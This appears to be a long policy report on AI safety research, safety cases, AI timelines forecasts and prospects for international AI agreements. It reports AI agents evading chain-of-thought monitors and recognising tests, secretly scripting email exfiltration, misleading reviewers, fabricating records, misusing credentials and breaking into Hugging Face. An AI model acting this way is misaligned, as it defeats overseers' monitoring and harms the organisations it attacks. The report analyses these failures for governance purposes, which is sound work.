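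One of the main safeguards for AI agents is a second AI model that monitors the agent and blocks harmful actions. The monitor may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Reading the chain of thought helps only if the agent writes down what it actually intends to do.

The British institute has tracked whether that still holds. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment "is not solved". In their pre-release tests, many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests than GPT-6 Astra, which was released only in September. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. thezvi noted that monitors with access to both the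 reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

A fix for one problem can cause another. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. A standard that required such training might have made this agent less safe.

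### What would a convincing safety case contain?

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024 and described four arguments a developer could make:

1. The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. It might be able to, but controls such as monitoring would stop it.
3. It could cause one despite the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
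4. Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

The argument that a model can't do dangerous tasks is the easiest to support, because a test can show that the model fails at them. But this argument stops working as models improve. Once OpenAI puts a model in the Critical category for cybersecurity, the company has to argue instead that its controls are sufficient or that the model is trustworthy, and the evidence for those claims is weaker.

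In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage people's work. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but disagreed with some of the reasoning. The exercise was useful, but it also showed that two expert organisations can accept the same conclusion for partly different reasons, so regulators in Washington and Beijing will need rules for deciding which reasons count.

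Testing alone can't support the argument from trustworthiness, because ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 tests with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, and a model that does 10 million tasks a day could then fail 3,000 times daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

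Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI has acknowledged the difficulty, writing that it wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test" (quoted in РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026). It now combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI auditors that search for failures. Infobae reported that the auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. The auditors can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

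| What an agreement needs | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that detect danger | In regular use | Models recognise tests or cheat, and results depend on the format |
| Meaningful thresholds | Each company sets its own | Governments disagree about tolerable risk |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Partial, mostly from developers | Newer models are harder to monitor |
| A way to judge safety cases | Early templates and pilots | No shared rules on what counts as enough evidence |

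### Two research deadlines

AI companies have occasionally set dates for solving these problems. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

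The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI spread the remaining staff across other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

OpenAI is very unlikely to meet its July 2027 deadline. The team that set it no longer exists, and in December 2026 the company was still explaining why alignment is difficult even to measure. This is little evidence about whether four years would have been enough with the promised resources, but it shows that a research timetable can fail because a company changes its priorities, long before the science is settled.

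Dario Amodei set the other target in April 2025, in an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability means studying a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing, which would help with models that behave differently when tested. Amodei wanted it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He bet that researchers would develop a fuller check, a sort of brain scan for AI, in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

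Progress since then has been mixed. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals linked to the model treating a situation as possibly fake. When they suppressed those signals, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Amodei was hoping for this sort of result, which a conventional test would not have revealed. But in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had scaled back work on one of the field's most popular methods after a simpler technique proved better at detecting harmful requests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described models' inner workings as poorly understood.

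By the end of 2027, interpretability will probably help researchers find some problems that tests miss. It is less likely to detect most problems reliably. Someone would also have to prove that it was reliable, which would require knowing which problems it had failed to find.

### Could AI do the research faster?

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a narrower version of that idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

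They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel on a small open model:

1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. A monitor checked their code for banned shortcuts, such as using the test questions.
3. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
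4. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five could see it.
5. They tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved: (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score). A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined several tests by multiplying their results and taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

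The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues then compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person.

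That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

Another result is more relevant to frontier models. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 therefore came close to Anthropic's result with about 2,400 training examples, but only on the ten failures the experiment measured.

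#### Errors that nobody notices

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more determined to deceive them might do better.

The larger limitation is that every failure in the experiment already had a good test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the parts of alignment research that have no such test. AI systems doing this research might produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Even without any sabotage, developers would then release a dangerous model because they believed it was safe.

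Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that progress will be uneven. Automated research could shorten work on known, measurable failures from months to days. It would help much less with the most important question for an agreement, whether the tests cover the failures that matter. Slow experiments may also limit automated research, since some failures could appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't run hundreds of those trials in a weekend.

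### From a paper to a common standard

After researchers find something useful, governments still have to turn it into a requirement. The discovery that models recognise when they are being tested is an example.

In March 2024, an Anthropic employee reported that Claude 3 Opus had written during a test that an odd sentence about pizza toppings might be there to check whether it was paying attention. In May 2025, a systematic study by Joe Needham and colleagues showed that frontier models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Two months later, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. By February 2026, the problem of models recognising tests was among the main findings of the International AI Safety Report.

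So the finding reached an official text quickly, but as a goal rather than a standard. A standard would have to specify how testers measure whether a model has recognised a test, how much recognition makes the result invalid, and what the developer must do in that case. Hsu and Arnesen's study shows that researchers were still working out the basics in November 2026.

Principles for AI agents also need more detail before they can serve as requirements. A companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent. Engineers would still need to know how fast the agent has to stop, who may stop it and how a tester can check that it meets these requirements.

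#### Three speeds

The European code of practice was produced quickly, in a little over nine months. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, led by independent experts including Bengio, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the code on 10 July. They could move quickly because a law already required the code, and because the code left companies a lot of discretion, including over how to define their own levels of risk.

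Europe's formal AI standards have taken much longer. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by the end of April 2025. These standards cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software more than frontier models. The bodies missed the deadline and adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. The EU then postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, with some following in August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for delaying these duties, which had already been passed into law, was that the standards weren't finished.

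The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Experts from its member countries draft the text, and the members then have 12 weeks to vote on it. To pass, it needs support from two thirds of the members taking part in the work, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, which is easier to reach than consensus.

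If work on a standard for test recognition began in January 2027, it would be ready in about October 2027 at the pace of the European code, or in January 2030 at ISO's usual pace. By the later date, more than four and a half years after Needham's paper, several generations of models would have appeared, and any fixed set of test questions would probably be useless.

Standards bodies can partly avoid this by standardizing the test procedure but not the test questions. For example, they could require developers to report how each new model's test results differ from its behavior in real use. AI safety institutes could then update the questions every few months. This seems achievable by the end of 2027 among countries that already cooperate. A common pass mark for dangerous models would take longer, because governments would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

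### When might alignment be solved?

Few researchers give a date. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who answered a question about the alignment problem, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Only 20% of respondents to another question thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The survey is old for this field, and it did not ask when anyone would solve alignment.

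The available estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. OpenAI's team aimed for 2027 when it was recruiting researchers. Amodei's range for being able to check a model's internals thoroughly extends to 2035, and that would be only one part of a solution. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence think the work could take decades. These estimates also refer to different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

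Part of the problem is that there is no agreed test for when alignment is solved. A proof is complete when other mathematicians can check it, and a vaccine works if fewer people fall ill, but a model that has behaved well for a year may still behave badly in a situation it has not yet faced. Methods that worked on that model may also fail on a successor with new abilities. The UN panel raised this possibility when it asked whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

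Whether a safety problem counts as solved also depends on how much risk people will accept. A company might be satisfied with a coding assistant that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, but nobody should accept that rate from a system that manages a power grid.

Negotiators would do better to ask for a safety case that covers one model and one use and has an expiry date. Researchers could plausibly support such cases for limited uses by the end of 2027, mainly by showing that a model can't do something harmful or that it is under strong controls. For models that can defeat those controls, the case would have to show that the model itself is trustworthy, and no method available in 2026 can do that.

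## Can agreements arrive in time, and do crises speed them up?

At the pace of past treaties, a binding agreement on frontier AI would take effect in the early 2030s. Some forecasters now expect AI systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, only quick and modest agreements could be in place before then. Others don't expect comparable milestones until the 2040s, by which time even slow treaty talks could have finished. A crisis can speed up an agreement, as happened in 1963 and 1986, but mostly when diplomats have already drafted much of it.

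### What the forecasts predict

In METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is easily misread as how long an agent can work alone. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

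The tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer has to be able to score them. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would often be faster. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third. So the horizon is a better measure of the trend than of whether AI can do a particular job.

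Other forecasts use milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives its newest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records at predicting world events, and reports its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish in leading venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the most recent of these surveys.

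| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a basic Turing test, a language test, a maths exam and a video game challenge | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
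| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The two AI Impacts questions sound nearly identical, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while the FRI dates are conditional on this kind of AI arriving before 2100.

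### Why some forecasters expect 2027

The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates earlier all year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, the project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

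Then METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

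Lifland and colleagues used METR's guess that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November under a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

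A forecast that moves this far because of one report could move back after the next, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The report also says staff felt about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, a figure that came from informal polls and interviews.

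Other people who take short timelines seriously are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive.

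### Why others expect it later

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these forecasts with records of real work inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

If both measures doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or only 20 months. Part of the gap also comes from the human baseline, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, but four months of data from one company are not enough to show that it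 will. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think, contrary to METR's reading, that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Forecasters who expected slow AI progress have done badly lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the predictions of the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd sits on FRI's panel and also did poorly on some questions. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 94% in September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

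The AI Impacts survey has a similar problem. Its respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. The survey also reached few people at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that AI can run a hospital or a factory, and the forecasters who expected little effect on employment and GDP by now were right.

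### Which would come first?

If Lifland and colleagues are right, no treaty will arrive in time, because governments would have to start and finish one faster than any of the ten treaties examined earlier. Governments could still open an incident channel, exchange test methods and hold companies to national law.

The timing is closest for Metaculus's date of October 2032. With a mandate in January 2028 and the median pace of the treaties that took effect, an agreement would be in force in early 2032, a few months before that date. If the mandate came a year later, the agreement would take effect too late. If researchers are right about 2042, even the slowest pace would be fast enough, with an agreement in force in early 2041.

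None of these milestones is a safe deadline, however. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused an international incident even though they could not replace a company's researchers.

### What earlier crises sped up

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. During the crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, 235 days after the crisis ended, and the line opened that August. The two countries and Britain also signed a partial ban on nuclear tests on 5 August 1963, and the ban took effect in October.

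Most of the preparation for the test ban came before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had opened talks in Geneva in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, American and British delegates proposed a draft that banned tests everywhere except underground, and Moscow rejected it. The final talks in July 1963 took less than two weeks. The crisis had changed what Moscow and Washington wanted, and they already had a usable draft.

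It did not solve the hardest dispute, which was over inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory if the ban was to cover underground tests as well, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides left underground tests out and continued them for decades. France and China didn't join the ban.

The response to Chernobyl was faster still. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Members of the IAEA adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. It took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. The members again had something to build on, because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985 and already had staff and a meeting hall.

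Rules on how to run reactors safely took longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after the Chernobyl accident.

Both crises quickly produced ways for countries to warn one another, and one produced a ban that countries could verify from outside each other's territory. Neither quickly produced an agreement that let inspectors in.

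Some crises don't lead to an agreement. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Negotiators already had a long draft on biological weapons inspections, which the US government had rejected in July. It kept that position after the attacks, and in December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Having a draft ready doesn't help if an essential country objects to its contents. COVID-19 did lead to a treaty text, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

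### The 2026 incidents and what followed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably done it. METR later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

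| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Step | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Nothing known |
| 12 September | 58 | Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic's work with METR on the speed of its research |
| 21 September | 67 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | The annual UN meeting of leaders |
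| 25 September | 71 | The United States and China announce an incident channel and dialogue | Agreement in May to hold talks on AI |
| 29 September | 75 | White House accord with six companies | Company safety frameworks |
| 9 November | 116 | Paris Call | The Evian meeting in June |

The clearest effects were on the companies. OpenAI's pause was part of its response to the attack, Axios reported. Amodei's essay, in which he asked all frontier laboratories to slow down, was also a response to the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) supported Amodei's call. Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it.

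Work on METR's report on Anthropic started earlier, although the report looks like another response. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the work began "well before" the company committed to embedded evaluators, and separately from that commitment.

The incidents probably helped bring about the White House accord, though nobody can prove it. Trump had opposed new guardrails, but 75 days after the disclosure he signed a text on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but its signatories include Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Paris Call. American companies may therefore find it easier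 to make a promise to their own president than to a group of foreign governments.

The incidents seem to have changed the content of the international texts more than their timing. Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk before the attack, but the attack gave them an obvious reason to want a channel for AI incidents. The Paris meeting followed from a summit held 29 days before the disclosure. The meeting's warnings about loss of control and its interest in sharing incident reports would have been less prominent in a year with fewer incidents.

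Timing alone does not show that a crisis sped up an agreement. The signing ceremony for China's WAICO took place on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the two were unrelated. The attack also did not visibly help the November talks on autonomous weapons.

Chernobyl is the closest comparison. To act as quickly as they did then, governments would have to adopt a convention on reporting AI incidents by 16 December 2026, and no forum has begun negotiating one. The 1986 accident spread radiation over other countries, and everyone could measure it. In 2026 the victims were mostly companies and public websites, the damage was limited, and most of the evidence belonged to the developers. There was also no AI equivalent of the IAEA with reporting guidelines already written.

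### Prepare now, or wait for governments to want it?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments won't build meaningful institutions before a crisis gives them a reason to. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from anyone else. The United States and China would both have to expose valuable secrets to inspectors, and smaller countries have little to offer in return.

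He also argues that talks that begin over deepfakes or jobs may end when the world is worried about pathogens, and that leaders will then reopen whatever their officials had settled. He thinks this nearly happened to the European Union's AI Act, which started as technical legislation and almost failed once heads of government took an interest.

He expects agreements to come from hurried summits on one urgent problem. His precedents are the Washington Naval Treaty, signed when Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants experts to write short proposals before a crisis, so that leaders can adopt parts of them in late-night negotiations. Otherwise, he warns, a crisis could produce an agreement as damaging as the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War.

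Critics can reply that the first real AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to negotiate, but even if that is true, it doesn't make an early institution more likely to succeed. A stronger reply comes from Leicht's own example, the Iran deal, which worked for a time because the IAEA already had inspectors, equipment and decades of practice. Diplomats could not have created these at a summit. The 1986 notification convention depended on the same agency, which governments had founded for other reasons long before either crisis.

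Leicht wrote before the incidents of 2026, and the year's events have mostly fit his argument. The United States preferred a bilateral arrangement with China and a voluntary accord at home. The middle powers did more than he expected, but neither the United States nor China signed their call for an institution.

#### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would rather have governments agree on the rules now. Their treaty would work in stages:

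1. National AI safety institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as algorithms improve.
2. Any developer that trains a model above it must accept tests during development, along with checks on its security and management.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case.
4. If they conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the country where it is being built must make sure that development pauses.

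The advantage is that a government that signs accepts only the possibility of a pause. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated should expect the final stage never to happen, so it should see little downside to signing. Scholefield and colleagues say the United States and China would both have to join.

Earlier proposals set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Leading developers passed the top of that range years ago, so the treaty's tests and checks would apply to them from the first day. Only the pause would depend on what the institutes found.

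A deeper objection is that the pause would be required just when complying meant giving up the most. A model dangerous enough to trigger it would probably also be the most valuable model in the world. Its home government could dispute the finding that the model was dangerous, and the science is unsettled enough to make that easy.

The argument over Anthropic's models shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a threshold has been crossed. In August 2026, the company published a report on the risk that AI would automate its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet"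 a related threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress", while Cotra thinks it already has. The people disagreeing here have unusual access or expertise and no wish to fight each other. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have less information and more at stake, so they would probably find it harder to agree.

A treaty could deal with this by making the pause automatic whenever the institutes disagree. The burden would then fall on the developer, but the United States would be less likely to sign.

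Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may act only after concrete harm, and they want incident reporting to start first. On that point they are close to Leicht. A short draft convention on reporting AI incidents would suit both. It could be kept ready until leaders wanted it, and the AI safety institutes could test its definitions in the meantime.

### What would a slowdown buy?

Several people have asked for more time instead of faster diplomacy. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei's pacing proposal is milder, since development would continue more slowly.

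OpenAI has suggested a way to measure how fast models are improving. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published how the "perplexity" of its models had changed over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and it falls as the model gets better. Companies could agree to limit how fast it falls. But this measure would miss improvements from later training and better tools, which account for much of what agents can do.

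One of the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues puts the superhuman AI researcher in September 2027. If companies slowed down in January 2027 and progress were otherwise steady, the date would move like this:

| Step taken in January 2027 | New date |
|---|---|
| Development at half speed | May 2028 |
| One-year pause | September 2028 |
| Two-year pause | September 2029 |

A year would be enough to write a code of practice at the pace of the European one, set up a working incident channel and test monitoring devices in a few data centres. Companies could also improve their security in that time, because this needs no new science. Within two years, governments could bring a treaty into force if they got a mandate immediately and matched the fastest of the ten precedents. At the median pace, they would adopt the text in November 2029, two months after the two years had ended.

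Both delays would be shorter than the five years that researchers think they need before states can check what a busy data centre is computing. Two years would probably also be too short to establish whether a very capable model can be trusted, which some researchers expect to take decades.

A pause can also create risks when it ends. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 after two years. Factories would have made many more chips in the meantime. Unless the pause also covered research on efficiency, or companies resumed gradually, the first models afterwards could be a much bigger advance than any so far.

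In August, the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. A year-long pause by American companies alone would use up that lead, though a six-month pause might not. Companies that agreed to hold back products could also face trouble under competition law, so even a voluntary pause might need help from the White House, which opposes one.

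## How do political promises compare with expert assessments?

Politicians, UN officials and campaigners have set several dates for an international agreement on frontier AI, the earliest being the end of 2026. Most of these dates are aspirations. A government that promises to work towards a single set of global standards, as Britain has, can fail to achieve them without having said anything false. A few leaders have instead made predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. To assess either kind of statement, it helps to know which instrument the speaker means, when it should be ready, whose consent it needs and what has happened so far.

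### What Sunak and his critics got wrong

Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, closed the Bletchley Park summit by predicting that its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that they showed governments had both the will and the capability to control AI. Three years later, the testing institute he founded wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it said this was highly uncertain, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The letter suggests that the government had not secured control of the technology.

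Sunak overestimated how much a signature would change, but some of his critics were wrong about China. They had told him it would never agree to a text, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration. A year later, after months of reported resistance, Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

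Sunak was more careful about legislation. According to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, he told reporters that binding requirements "will likely be necessary", but that governments first had to learn from testing what to legislate for. California and the European Union have since passed binding rules, but Britain has not, although it has done more testing than almost any other government.

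### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council at which the heads of two leading AI companies asked governments for rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their requests, and those of two other speakers, were fairly specific, as Xinhua reported them:

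- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share vulnerabilities.
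- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had broken into, suggested that developers should have to share full records of what their agents do.

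The press reports give no date for any of this.

The governments at the meeting disagreed about whether to regulate AI internationally. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling governments that they couldn't be left to prevent a disaster alone. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted the world to regulate AI as it had regulated nuclear technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

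China's position was less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He also warned against cliques that force countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. China could therefore support a system for reporting incidents but reject any limit on publishing model weights.

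The Security Council can act much faster than a treaty conference when its members agree. In 2004 it unanimously required all UN members to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by terrorists and other private groups, and the requirement was binding immediately, without ratification. The council could adopt Amodei's narrowest proposal the same way if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already given up biological weapons, however they are made. The new part of the proposal would be duties for AI developers, and Kratsios's objection applies to those duties.

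Neither ABC News nor Xinhua reported a decision by the council. Two days later the United States and China announced their incident channel, which covers a small part of what Altman and Amodei had asked for. Bengio wanted a published definition of an incident, but the two governments have not yet released one.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

A large company can gain from rules that hurt its smaller rivals more. If testing cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Common standards would also bind competitors who currently promise less.

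The other speakers had interests as well. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, asked for more use of open-source tools. Open models are also China's approach to AI, which helps explain Fu's enthusiasm. Kratsios said he wanted allies to share in the benefits of American AI, which American companies sell. UN officials want the UN to have a role, and campaigners need the public to see the problem as urgent.

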